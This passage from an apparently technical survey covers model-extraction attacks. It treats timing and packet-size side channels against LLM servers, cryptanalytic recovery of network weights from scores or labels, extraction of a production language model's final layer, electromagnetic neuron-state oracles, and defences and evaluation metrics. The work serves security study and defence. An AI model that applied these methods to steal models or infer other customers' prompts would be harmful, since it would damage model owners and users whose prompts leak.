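Network delays and other customers' requests make a fast reply harder to recognize. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) compared pairs of cached and uncached requests on a live server. With only the server's normal users present, the cached request was faster in 79.0% of pairs. This fell to 63.3% when two programs added a steady stream of requests. Using eight programs instead of two made no further statistically detectable difference.

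An attacker can compensate by repeating the comparison and taking the majority result. If each comparison is right with probability p, the majority of an odd number k is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from (k + 1)/2 to k, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k comparisons. On the server without added load, five comparisons give the right answer about 93% of the time. With the added load, five give 74%, and the attacker needs about 30 to get back to 93%. Even then, the chance of making ten correct decisions in a row is only about one half.

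The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. In a real attack, they would be independent only if the attacker could remove their own earlier guesses from the cache each time.

### What padding, batching and isolation cost

Defences against eavesdroppers change the packets. Wei and colleagues tested padding, which adds meaningless bytes, and batching, which holds back tokens and sends several together. McDonald and Bar Or also tried inserting fake packets. The simplest defence against other customers is to give each customer a separate prompt cache. Chu and colleagues measured how this affects performance.

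| Defence | Source | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad all packets to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy falls to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as many bytes of content |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | Wei and colleagues | Near guessing for two speculation methods, but still 27 to 34% for REST with known questions | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of content |
| Send 20 rounds of tokens together | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy with known questions falls to between 9% and 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
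| Insert fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini | Typically 2 to 3 times as much traffic |
| Separate the caches | Chu and colleagues | Customers can't detect one another's prompts | First token takes 2 to 39% longer |

OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding to their streamed answers after McDonald and Bar Or reported *Whisper Leak*. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The padding obscures each packet's size but leaves the timing unchanged, and some of the noise it adds averages out over a long answer.

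Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can still send two prompts with the same beginning and see whether the second reply comes faster. To prevent that, the provider would have to turn off caching or delay the faster replies.

### Mirage

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on timing. An attacker searching for a secret has to try many continuations of the same prefix, which ordinary customers rarely do. Mirage therefore counts the different continuations that each customer sends after a sensitive prefix. By default, it answers the first at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown, in which Mirage delays replies to match a slow cache miss (the 97th percentile of recent misses, plus a margin).

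Holding back only the first token would cause the next few to arrive in a burst, so Mirage delays the whole answer by the same amount. If the first token is ready after time t and the target is τ, the delay is

Δ = max(0, τ − t)

In one test, the first token normally took 150 milliseconds. During an attack it took 418, so the delay was about 268 milliseconds.

The security bound depends on δ, the largest difference between the rates at which any test could flag hits and misses. If δ is 0, timing reveals nothing, and if it is 1, the attacker can always tell them apart. Yan and Zhang prove that each delayed guess reveals at most δ bits of information. If the secret has H bits of uncertainty and the attacker gets N guesses before the lockdown, recovering it with certainty requires at least

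k ≥ N + (H − N)/δ

guesses in total, counting one bit for each early guess. From a classifier's performance, Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06. A secret with a million equally likely values has about 20 bits of uncertainty. With one early guess, the attacker would need at least 1 + 19/0.06, or 318 guesses, compared with 20 if every guess revealed a full bit.

The estimate of δ could be too low, because a better classifier might score higher. The first classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Another test, which also used the gaps between tokens, scored up to 0.63 on one model. Some of that may be noise, but applying the same conversion to 0.63 would put δ at 0.26 and reduce the minimum to 75 guesses.

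The proof also assumes that Mirage counts every guess against the same prefix, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does. A patient attacker could wait for the count to decay, so the defence relies on the victim's text leaving the cache first. Chu and colleagues report cache lifetimes from five minutes to days, and this assumption is safer for services with shorter lifetimes.

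In tests on three models, Mirage reduced the success of three published attacks from as much as 92.4% to at most 0.4%. It slowed the first token of ordinary public prompts by about 1.5%, while separate caches slowed it by 44 to 46% on the largest model. Mirage does not disguise packet sizes, so it does not protect against an eavesdropper who uses them.

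## Extraction from the model's answers alone

An attacker can also copy a model using nothing but its answers. A side-channel attack should beat this baseline whenever its attacker can see outputs, since anyone with both traces and answers could discard the traces and run the query attack. The traces are worth recording only if they save queries or computing time, or bring a network within reach that the answers alone would not. (The baseline doesn't apply to a device that shows no answers, such as the stolen drone in section two.)

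Extraction from the model's answers alone is a strong baseline on suitable networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that recovered the roughly 100,000 weights of a digit classifier with about 30 queries per weight. The largest error in any weight was about a billionth, far smaller than the errors in the electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues. But the 2020 attack works only on small networks that meet a long list of conditions, and most later research tries to relax those conditions.

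### Training a substitute

In the simpler method, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records its answers and trains a new network, called a substitute, on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe a cycle in which attackers use earlier answers to choose more informative queries. They also cite research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources.

Substitute training works even when the model returns only hard labels, and the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture. However, the substitute's weights reveal nothing about the original's, because even the owner would get different weights by training the same network twice. The substitute may also disagree with the original on inputs unlike the ones the attacker queried.

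An attacker can instead treat the answers as equations and solve them for the weights. If this succeeds, the copy is functionally equivalent to the original. The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input and receives the network's raw score. It also assumes that the network uses only ReLU activations and 64-bit arithmetic.

### Critical points give the weights up to scale

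A ReLU network is piecewise linear. While no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. The rate changes abruptly at a critical point, where the input to some neuron's ReLU crosses zero.

Take the neuron from section one, y = ReLU(3a − 2b + 1), and hold b at 2. As a increases, y stays at 0 until a reaches 1 and then rises by 3 per unit, so (1, 2) is a critical point. The attacker can find it by binary search: measure the slope at both ends of an interval, halve the interval and keep the half whose ends have different slopes. Holding b at 5 instead gives a second critical point, (3, 5). The neuron's total is zero at both. If the unknown weights are u and v and the unknown bias is c, then

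u + 2v + c = 0

3u + 5v + c = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2u + 3v = 0, so v = −2u/3. Substituting this into the first equation gives c = u/3. The two weights and the bias are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2/3 to 1/3, which matches the true values of 3, −2 and 1 after dividing by 3. Researchers call these ratios the neuron's signature. The missing scale is harmless because the next layer can compensate for it.

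The neuron's critical points all lie on the line 3a − 2b + 1 = 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, and determining the hyperplane for a neuron with 784 inputs normally takes 784 critical points.

An attacker who can measure slopes needs only one boundary point per first-layer neuron. At (1, 2), the neuron's slopes are 3 along a and −2 along b on the active side, and both are 0 on the inactive side. If the next layer multiplies y by 4, the network's output slopes change by 12 along a and −8 along b across the boundary, so the ratio of the b slope to the a slope is still −2/3. Other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so their effects cancel when the attacker subtracts one side's slopes from the other's.

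A network with several outputs gives several copies of this measurement. If the neuron also feeds a second output with a weight of −1, that output's slopes change by −3 and 2, again in the ratio −2/3. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines these copies to reduce numerical error without extra queries.

### Which side is active?

The signature also fits ReLU(−3a + 2b − 1), which has the same critical points but is active on the opposite side. For a single neuron, an attacker can distinguish the two by varying a from the point (1, 2). Increasing a changes the output and decreasing it does not, so the weight on a is positive.

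Inside a deep network, the same small step also affects other neurons, and the output changes in both directions. In the general case, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to test.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this obstacle with a method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker chooses a small input change that affects the target neuron strongly and the other neurons in its layer weakly. ReLU passes on the change in the target neuron when the neuron is active and blocks it when the neuron is inactive, so the output usually changes more on the active side. A single comparison can mislead, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points.

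They tried the method on a network that sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 1,249,802 parameters. They estimated that a 256-core computer could find the signs in about 30 minutes, using algebraic shortcuts for the first two hidden layers and the last one. The experiment didn't recover the unsigned weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* later combined the recovery of weights and signs and reduced sign recovery to an insignificant share of the work, but its networks had at most 100 hidden neurons.

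### Peeling off a layer

Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights and signs, they can calculate its outputs for any input. They can then treat those outputs as the inputs to a network with one fewer layer and repeat the attack.

The second layer is harder to extract because the attacker can't set its inputs freely. These inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and on average about half are zero. A weight multiplied by zero doesn't affect the output, so each critical point reveals only part of a neuron's signature. Suppose one point reveals that a neuron's first two weights are in the ratio 1 to −2/3, and another reveals that its second and third are in the ratio 1 to −3. Both ratios include the second weight, so the attacker can combine them to get 1, −2/3 and 2.

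The attacker also finds critical points from every layer, mixed together. Points that belong to the same neuron in the target layer give consistent signatures, while points from deeper layers give results that look random, so the attacker keeps only the points whose signatures agree.

Errors also grow with depth. In the 2020 attack, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer could become 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore refined their estimate of each layer before extracting the next. Extracting their largest network, which had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. Extracting a network with layers of 80, 40, 20 and 1, and only 4,020 weights, took about 370,000 queries.

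None of their networks had more than three hidden layers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Normal Alignment* that an attack by Liu and others, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, extended practical extraction from raw scores to networks with eight hidden layers.

### Rounding and low precision

An attacker measures a slope by subtracting two nearly equal scores, so rounding can hide the difference. Suppose a service rounds scores to two decimal places and the true slope is 3. If the attacker raises the input a by 0.001, the score rises by 0.003, and the reported change is either 0 or 0.01. A step of 1 would give the slope to within 0.01, but it may cross another neuron's boundary and combine the slopes on either side.

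Abad and colleagues tested 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic. Combining all the outputs improved the recovered signatures, particularly at 32 bits. They also tried the longest possible steps, but at lower precision their test for staying within one linear region sometimes accepted steps that had left it. Partly for this reason, Qaiss and colleagues judged that query attacks could not be applied to their 16-bit convolutional networks.

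The inputs have to be precise too. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which rules out steps of a millionth. An attacker needs an interface that accepts arbitrary numbers, and many image services don't offer one.

### Hard labels

If a service returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", the attacker cannot observe the slopes of the model's output. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes, and this boundary bends where it crosses a neuron's hyperplane.

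Suppose a small classifier calculates b − y, where y is our neuron's output. It answers "cat" below 2, "dog" between 2 and 5, and "horse" above 5. The boundary between cat and dog is the horizontal line b = 2 while the neuron is inactive. Once a exceeds 1, the neuron is active and the boundary becomes b = a + 1, so it bends at (1, 2). The boundary between dog and horse bends at (3, 5). These are the two critical points from before, so an attacker who sees only labels can calculate the same signature.

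In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) call such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both a decision boundary and a neuron's hyperplane. The attacker follows a boundary until it bends, measures the boundary's direction on each side of the bend, then works out which dual points belong to the same neuron. An earlier hard-label attack handled at most four hidden neurons, because the time it took to find signs grew exponentially.

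To find a sign, Carlini and colleagues walk along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk tends to be shorter on the active side, where the target neuron passes on more of the change. Each dual point gives one vote. If votes are correct with probability ½ + d, the number needed to keep the chance of error below α is at most about

N = ln(1/α) / (2d²)

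An error rate of 1% requires about 100 dual points when votes are right 65% of the time, about 920 at 55%, and nearly 5,800 at 52%.

The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers. The paper describes the result as a successful extraction, but the experiment tested the recovery of signatures and signs separately, assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers, and calculated the boundary's direction from the model itself instead of through queries. The reported 16 hours for recovering signatures exclude the time needed to sort dual points, which would have been weeks. The experiment therefore supports the method's individual steps but does not establish whether an outsider could have stolen this network.

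### The dispute over polynomial cost

An attack runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim that the hard-label attack does so. They point out that the attacker has to see every neuron switch between active and inactive, and that some neurons in trained networks almost never do.

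An attack can leave out a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always active affects every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack. Ito and colleagues found that as networks get deeper, it takes exponentially more queries to make some neurons switch between inactive and active. If a neuron never switches, no number of queries will reveal its critical points.

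Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, looks for the missing weights in the next layer. If our neuron were always active, ReLU would have no effect and y would be 3a − 2b + 1. A later neuron that multiplied y by 2 would receive 6a − 4b + 2, and its critical points would expose that combination. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays active. It could be wrong on the rare inputs that switch the neuron off, but the attacker couldn't find those inputs.

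According to Ito and colleagues, the earlier hard-label paper described such neurons as rare. That may be true in many networks, but a single such neuron is enough to block the original attack. It is therefore safest to apply the polynomial result only to networks whose neurons all switch reasonably often. Cross-layer extraction handles the always-active neurons but doesn't make the other steps efficient.

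### Attacks from 2026

The first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks came in September 2026. Ito, Miura and Todo attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing that had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). They used only labels and recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

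Their sign method needs no extra queries. At a dual point, it compares the neuron's signature with the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary on each side of the bend. In the three-class example, those directions are (0, 1) on the left and (−1, 1) on the right, and their cosines with the signature (3, −2) are −0.55 and −0.98. The right-hand cosine has the larger absolute value, so the neuron is active on the right. In a larger network, a single point can give the wrong sign, but about 50 points were usually enough after a correction for the other neurons in the layer.

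The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes. The number of queries is a greater obstacle. At 1,000 queries a second, extracting a network with four hidden layers would take about two months, and one with six more than three years. The six-layer network has only 4% more parameters, but the researchers collected 20 times as many dual points for it. None of the test networks had an always-active neuron, so depth greatly increased the number of queries even without the problem that Ito and colleagues had identified a year earlier.

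| Attack | Answers | Network or part attacked | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons, 1 output | 100,480 | 3 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20, 1 output | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Hard labels | Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2,572 | 2.1 billion |
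| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Hard labels | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16, 10 classes | 13,546 | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Hard labels | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16, 10 classes | 14,090 | 106 billion |

The first two parameter counts leave out biases. The table omits the two CIFAR-10 networks with around a million parameters, because neither experiment was a complete attack through queries.

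The LeNet-5 result comes from *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). LeNet-5 is a small image classifier with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Max pooling complicates extraction because the output also bends when a different value becomes the largest. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had said that their attack would work on convolutional networks without modification, since a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. A convolutional layer also reuses its filters across the image, so Chen and colleagues could combine dual points from different positions to recover the same filter.

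An earlier attack on the same layers, which used raw scores, needed 164 million queries, about a thirteenth as many as the hard-label attack. The methods differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much protection an owner gains by withholding scores.

Chen and colleagues also sped up the sorting step by calculating an approximate signature from each dual point and grouping the points whose signatures are nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 dual points took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours by the earlier method. On a network with the same layer sizes as the 935,370-parameter classifier, they recovered the signatures of all 256 neurons in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second. The experiment still used the model's internal values to find the dual points.

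Signs remain hard to recover in larger networks. When Tang and colleagues tested the boundary-walking method on another CIFAR-10 classifier, its votes were right only 52 to 57% of the time. Even combined with an algebraic method, it got 43 of 512 signs wrong, and correcting them could have required 2⁵² guesses. Their own method, much like that of Ito and colleagues, compares the boundary's direction on each side, then combines the result with the same kind of algebra. It found all 512 signs, and all 320 in a digit classifier. However, the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the target layer.

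The newest attacks can thus extract complete networks with about 14,000 parameters when only labels are visible, and parts of networks with up to about a million parameters. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know a convolutional network's architecture, and other recent attacks target activation functions besides ReLU. A probe near the chip can also help find critical points, as the next section explains.

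Owners can make a model's geometry harder to recover. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposed inserting small networks that pass their inputs through almost unchanged. Each adds artificial hyperplanes where the model's output bends, and the attacker must separate these from the real ones. A little noise in the inserted networks keeps the new hyperplanes close enough to the real ones to matter. The experiments measured the effect on accuracy and speed, so they don't establish how well the defence would work against the attacks of 2026.

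### One layer of a production language model

Critical-point attacks are still far from working on a commercial language model, but simpler algebra has recovered one layer of one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits the last step of a transformer, which multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token. There are far fewer internal numbers than tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

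Suppose a model has two internal numbers, p and q, and three tokens with scores p, q and p + q. In every answer, the third score equals the sum of the other two. After collecting a few answers, an attacker would see that only two quantities vary independently and conclude that the layer has a width of two. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same answers, but can't tell p and q from other pairs of numbers that carry the same information, such as p + q and p − q.

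The services didn't return every token's score, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers could therefore make each token's probability appear in turn. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, whose widths are 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

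This extraction was partial, since all the earlier layers stayed secret. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder. One defence the paper suggests is to stop customers from adjusting token scores and viewing probabilities in the same request.

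## Attacks that combine measurements with queries

An attacker who holds a device and can also send it inputs can combine measurements with queries in two ways. The attacker can measure first to learn something the query attack requires, usually the architecture. Alternatively, the attacker can measure at every step of the query attack to answer a yes-or-no question that is hard to answer from the model's outputs.

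### Architecture first

Most of the query attacks in section six assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which several attacks in sections three and four can recover. An attacker who combines the two has to meet the requirements of both. For example, reading an architecture through a shared cache requires running a program on the victim's machine, and then extracting the weights requires an interface that accepts precise inputs. The recovered architecture also has to be correct, because a wrong layer size changes the equations the attacker solves for the weights.

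Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker who never extracts the weights. Maia and colleagues used architectures they recovered from magnetic signals to fool image classifiers. For each target, they trained a substitute with the recovered architecture on CIFAR-10 images, altered images slightly until the substitute misclassified them, and sent the altered images to the target. They made 5,000 attempts and repeated the test with substitutes that had other architectures. The table shows how often the target also misclassified the altered images.

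| Substitute's architecture | Target: AlexNet | Target: VGG-16 | Target: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from signals (Titan V card) | 60% | 73% | 91% |
| Identical to the target's | 63% | 74% | 93% |
| Best of the five other designs | 40% | 87% | 82% |
| Worst of the five other designs | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The recovered architectures worked almost as well as the true ones. But the best substitute for VGG-16 was a ResNet, so the right architecture doesn't always give the best attack. An attacker who had guessed a smaller ResNet for ResNet-101 would have succeeded at least 80% of the time. All the substitutes were also trained on the target's training dataset, which an outsider might not have.

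### A yes-or-no question about one neuron

When a model returns only labels, a query attacker struggles to find the inputs at which a neuron switches between active and inactive, identify that neuron, and tell on which side of the switch it is active. Coqueret and colleagues use electromagnetic traces for all three tasks. The traces help determine whether a neuron is in the same state for two given inputs. They call the procedure that determines this an oracle, and it can also compare the states of two different neurons.

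The leak comes from the code for ReLU. The microcontroller ran a constant-time version, the kind of defence section three described. The code turns the sign of a neuron's total into a 32-bit mask and combines the mask with the total. If the total is positive, the mask is 32 ones and the total passes through unchanged; if it is negative, the mask is 32 zeros and the result is 0. Both cases take the same time, but the Hamming weights of the masks differ by 32, the largest difference possible in a 32-bit value.

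The attacker doesn't need a profiling device to exploit this. They record traces for random inputs and use k-means clustering to divide them into two groups, then assign each new trace to the group with the nearer average. At first the attacker doesn't know which group is the active one, but detecting a switch only requires telling the groups apart. The same two groups work for the whole network as long as every neuron runs the same ReLU code.

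Coqueret and colleagues tested the oracle with 10,000 traces and 12 neurons. It was correct 85.9% of the time with a single trace. A majority vote over repeated traces of the same input raised this to over 99% with seven traces and 99.9% with 13.

### From states to weights

To find a critical point, the attacker tries random inputs until two of them put the target neuron in different states, then runs a binary search between them. For example, with b held at 2, the neuron from section one, y = ReLU(3a − 2b + 1), is inactive at a = 0 and active at a = 3. It is active at the midpoint, 1.5, so the switch lies between 0 and 1.5. It is inactive at 0.75 and active at 1.125, so the switch lies between those two values. The true value is 1. If the starting inputs are a distance L apart, getting within Δ of the switch takes about log₂(L/Δ) steps. Coqueret and colleagues needed an average of 40 oracle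 answers per critical point.

As section six explained, a neuron's critical points determine its weights up to scale. A binary search only gets close to each point, so the attacker looks for the best fit. With the weight on the first input fixed at 1, least squares chooses the other weights v₁ to vₙ and the bias c to minimise

Σ (x₀ + v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ + c)²

where the sum runs over the critical points and x₀ to xₙ are the neuron's inputs at each one. The attacker then moves on to the next layer, as in section six.

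The attacker chooses which neuron to watch, so they know which neuron each critical point belongs to. Sorting the points by neuron, a major obstacle for the label-only attacks in section six, is therefore unnecessary. The method also works beyond fully connected layers. Batch normalization, which rescales the values within a network, merges with the neighbouring weights. Average pooling has no weights, so the attacker can calculate its effect directly.

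The last layer has no ReLU, so it has no states to observe. Coqueret and colleagues train a replacement for it, using the random inputs from the earlier steps and the labels the model returned. Only this step uses the labels. The drone in section two never displays its classifications, but someone who stole it and could feed it chosen inputs could in principle still recover every layer except the last.

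### Signs and neurons that rarely switch

The attacker still has to find each neuron's sign. The oracle lets the attacker compare every neuron in a layer with one reference neuron and learn which of them share its state. This leaves two possible combinations of signs for the layer, depending on whether the reference neuron is active or inactive.

The attacker tries both signs for the layer, calculates the layer's outputs for each, and fits the first neuron of the next layer. The wrong sign replaces every ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), so the critical points no longer lie on one hyperplane. The correct sign gives the smaller fitting error. This takes no extra queries. In the microcontroller test, a single trace was enough to align a neuron's sign 99.7% of the time.

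Some neurons switch too rarely for the search to find enough critical points. The attacker identifies their usual state by comparing them with a neuron in the previous layer whose state is known. The attacker leaves out neurons that are almost always inactive and uses the next layer to recover those that are almost always active, as in the cross-layer extraction of Ito and colleagues. This recovers only the sum of the active neuron's bias and the bias of a neuron in the next layer, so the attacker needs one critical point of the active neuron to separate them.

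A more common difficulty is a neuron that switches normally but has one input that is nearly always zero, which hides that input's weight. Coqueret and colleagues found that such neurons can need up to ten times as many queries as ordinary ones. They recover the hidden weight through the next layer too, using the oracle to tell when the neuron is active. Ito and colleagues overcame a similar obstacle without measurements in their 2026 label-only attack by moving along the decision boundary towards inputs that made the missing value nonzero, or by using the next layer if no such inputs existed. Traces make these neurons easier to handle but aren't the only solution.

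### Results with a perfect oracle

Coqueret and colleagues extracted four classifiers. The numbers in the names of the fully connected networks are the sizes of their layers.

| Network | Parameters | Arithmetic | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | 64-bit | 142,000 | 99.5% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 | 5,234 | 32-bit | 400,000 | 88.4% |
| 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 935,370 | 64-bit | 77 million | 97.2% |
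| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 1,721,802 | 32-bit | 67 million | 93.2% |

MobileNetv1 is an image classifier designed for small devices, and the shortened version keeps its special convolutional layers and average pooling. Coqueret and colleagues measured fidelity for this shortened network and the largest one on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These images are realistic inputs, unlike the random noise that Ito and colleagues used in their 2026 experiment.

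Most of the disagreement between the copy and the original comes from the last layer. When Coqueret and colleagues attached the original last layer to their copy of MobileNetv1, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%. Errors also grew from layer to layer. In the 32-bit MobileNetv1, the largest error in a weight was about two millionths in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. In the hidden layers of the largest network, the largest error was about 5, so that copy doesn't match the original weight for weight, although it behaves much like it.

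The copies were accurate enough to prepare further attacks. Coqueret and colleagues altered images to fool the copies of the three larger networks and tested them on the originals. With two common methods, between 97.3% and 98.7% of the images also fooled the original, and with a third the range was 89.6% to 98.0%. (The paper's abstract gives different figures, 95.8% for MobileNetv1 and 96.7% for the largest network.)

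The baseline, a substitute for MobileNetv1 trained on the same queries and labels, reached a fidelity of only 21.1%. The comparison favours the oracle, because random inputs are useful for finding critical points but a substitute learns little about photographs from them.

### What real traces would cost

All four extractions assume an oracle that is always right after one trace. The measured oracle makes mistakes, and a single wrong answer can ruin a binary search. With 40 answers per critical point, an oracle that is right 85.9% of the time would locate only 0.2% of the points correctly, while one that is right 99.9% of the time would locate 96.1%. Reaching 99.9% accuracy takes 13 traces per answer, so the largest network would need about 870 million traces instead of 67 million. Even at 100 traces a second, collecting them would take more than three months.

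The attacker would then still have to handle the 3.9% of points that are wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra points and fitting many random subsets to identify the wrong ones, but they leave testing this to future work. The experiments separately support the claims that a real microcontroller leaks neuron states and that an attacker with reliable states can extract a large network, but they don't yet show a complete extraction from noisy traces.

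The attacker also needs physical access to the device, knowledge of the architecture and full control of the inputs. A device that accepts only ordinary image files would end the binary search early. The researchers also added a trigger around the ReLU code to mark when to record. They argue that an attacker could find the right moment without the trigger, because the ReLU pattern looks different from the multiplications before it. That is plausible on a microcontroller, but they leave chips that process many neurons in parallel to future work.

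### One network, with and without traces

The network with 935,370 parameters allows a rare comparison because Carlini and colleagues had already attacked the same design using only hard labels. Both teams trained it on CIFAR-10, but the resulting weights may differ.

| | Hard labels only | Hard labels and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Carlini and colleagues | Coqueret and colleagues |
| Layers recovered | The four hidden layers | All five |
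| Largest error in a hidden weight | About 4 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Earlier layers | Assumed perfect | Recovered by the attack, errors included |
| Fidelity | Not measured | 97.2% |
| Queries | No total | 77 million |
| Main shortcut | Used the model's internal values | Assumed a perfect oracle |
| Access | Queries | Queries and a probe near the chip |

The extra channel produced a complete copy, including the last layer, and more precise weights despite the accumulated errors. It also made recovering the signs simpler, since the oracle leaves one guess per layer. Carlini and colleagues needed about 8.5 hours on a 256-core computer to recover the signs, even with the dual points and boundary directions supplied in advance, and had to repeat the step for 13 difficult neurons.

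The time saved in sorting is harder to judge, because label-only methods have improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that sorting 100,000 dual points with the original method would take about 94 years for the first layer of a network with these layer sizes. Their own method, described in section six, took just over six hours for that layer.

Neither of the attacks being compared is finished. Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete extraction that uses only labels, but Ito and colleagues point out that its target is an artificial network with 32 inputs and specially constructed weights. The experiments on the CIFAR-10 network still rely on internal values.

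There is also no query count for a complete label-only attack on this network, so we don't know how many queries the traces save. The closest comparison is the four-layer digit classifier that Ito and colleagues extracted, which took about 390,000 queries per parameter. Coqueret and colleagues used about 82 per parameter, or roughly 1,070 if each answer takes 13 traces. The networks differ greatly in shape, but the gap is large enough to suggest that traces save many queries when the attacker sees only labels.

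Traces save fewer queries when the model returns raw scores. On the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons from section six, the 2020 query attack needed 3 million queries. The combined attack by Coqueret and colleagues needed about 6.4 million in simulation, though it recovered the weights more precisely. On a network with two hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, the combined attack needed about 320,000 queries, compared with 370,000 for the query attack. Measuring the device may not be worth the effort for an attacker who can see precise scores from a small network.

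### Blocking or replacing the oracle

An owner can stop this attack by hiding the neuron states. Coqueret and colleagues suggest masking the values, looking up ReLU's result in a table, or shuffling the order of the neurons in every run so that the attacker can't tell which neuron a signal belongs to. They did not test these defences.

An attacker who can also inject faults is active, and therefore stronger. Coqueret and colleagues cite DeepSteal, which used faults to recover some of the weight bits of large image classifiers and estimated the rest by training. They suggest that an attacker could also use faults instead of the traces to learn neuron states.

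## Measuring what an attack recovered

The two attacks on the 935,370-parameter network in section seven were hard to compare, partly because only one team measured fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues found the same problem in 47 papers, which had no measure in common. The right measure depends on what the attacker wanted. Most measures also mean little without a baseline, such as the score from guessing.

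### Architecture

Exact match is the share of test networks whose whole design the attacker got right. It treats a copy with one missing layer as a complete failure. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, gives partial credit by counting the fewest layers one must insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered sequence into the true one. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) divides this count by the length of the true sequence and averages over N test networks:

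error rate = (1/N) Σ ED(ŝᵢ, sᵢ) / |sᵢ|

Here ŝᵢ is the recovered sequence, sᵢ is the true one and |sᵢ| is its number of layers. The paper's attack had an error rate below 0.07 for VGG and ResNet networks.

Suppose the true sequence is convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, ReLU, fully connected, and the attacker misses the pooling layer. One insertion corrects the recovered sequence, so the error rate is 1/6, or about 0.17. In a position-by-position comparison, only the first two layers would match, because every later layer has moved up by one.

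Some papers instead count the moments in a trace that the attacker labelled correctly, which gives long steps more influence than short ones. Maia and colleagues labelled 96.8% of moments correctly but recovered the exact sequence for only 62.5% of networks, with an average normalized edit distance of 0.118. In *DeepTheft*, Gao and colleagues report 1 minus the normalized edit distance as accuracy, so their 99.75% means an average distance of 0.0025, not that 99.75% of networks were exactly right. None of these figures covers hyperparameters, so a layer of the right type counts as correct even if its filter size is wrong.

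An attacker who matches a trace against a list of known designs can report the rank of the true design, provided it is on the list. The report must also state the list's length, because ranking first among five designs is much easier than ranking first among a thousand.

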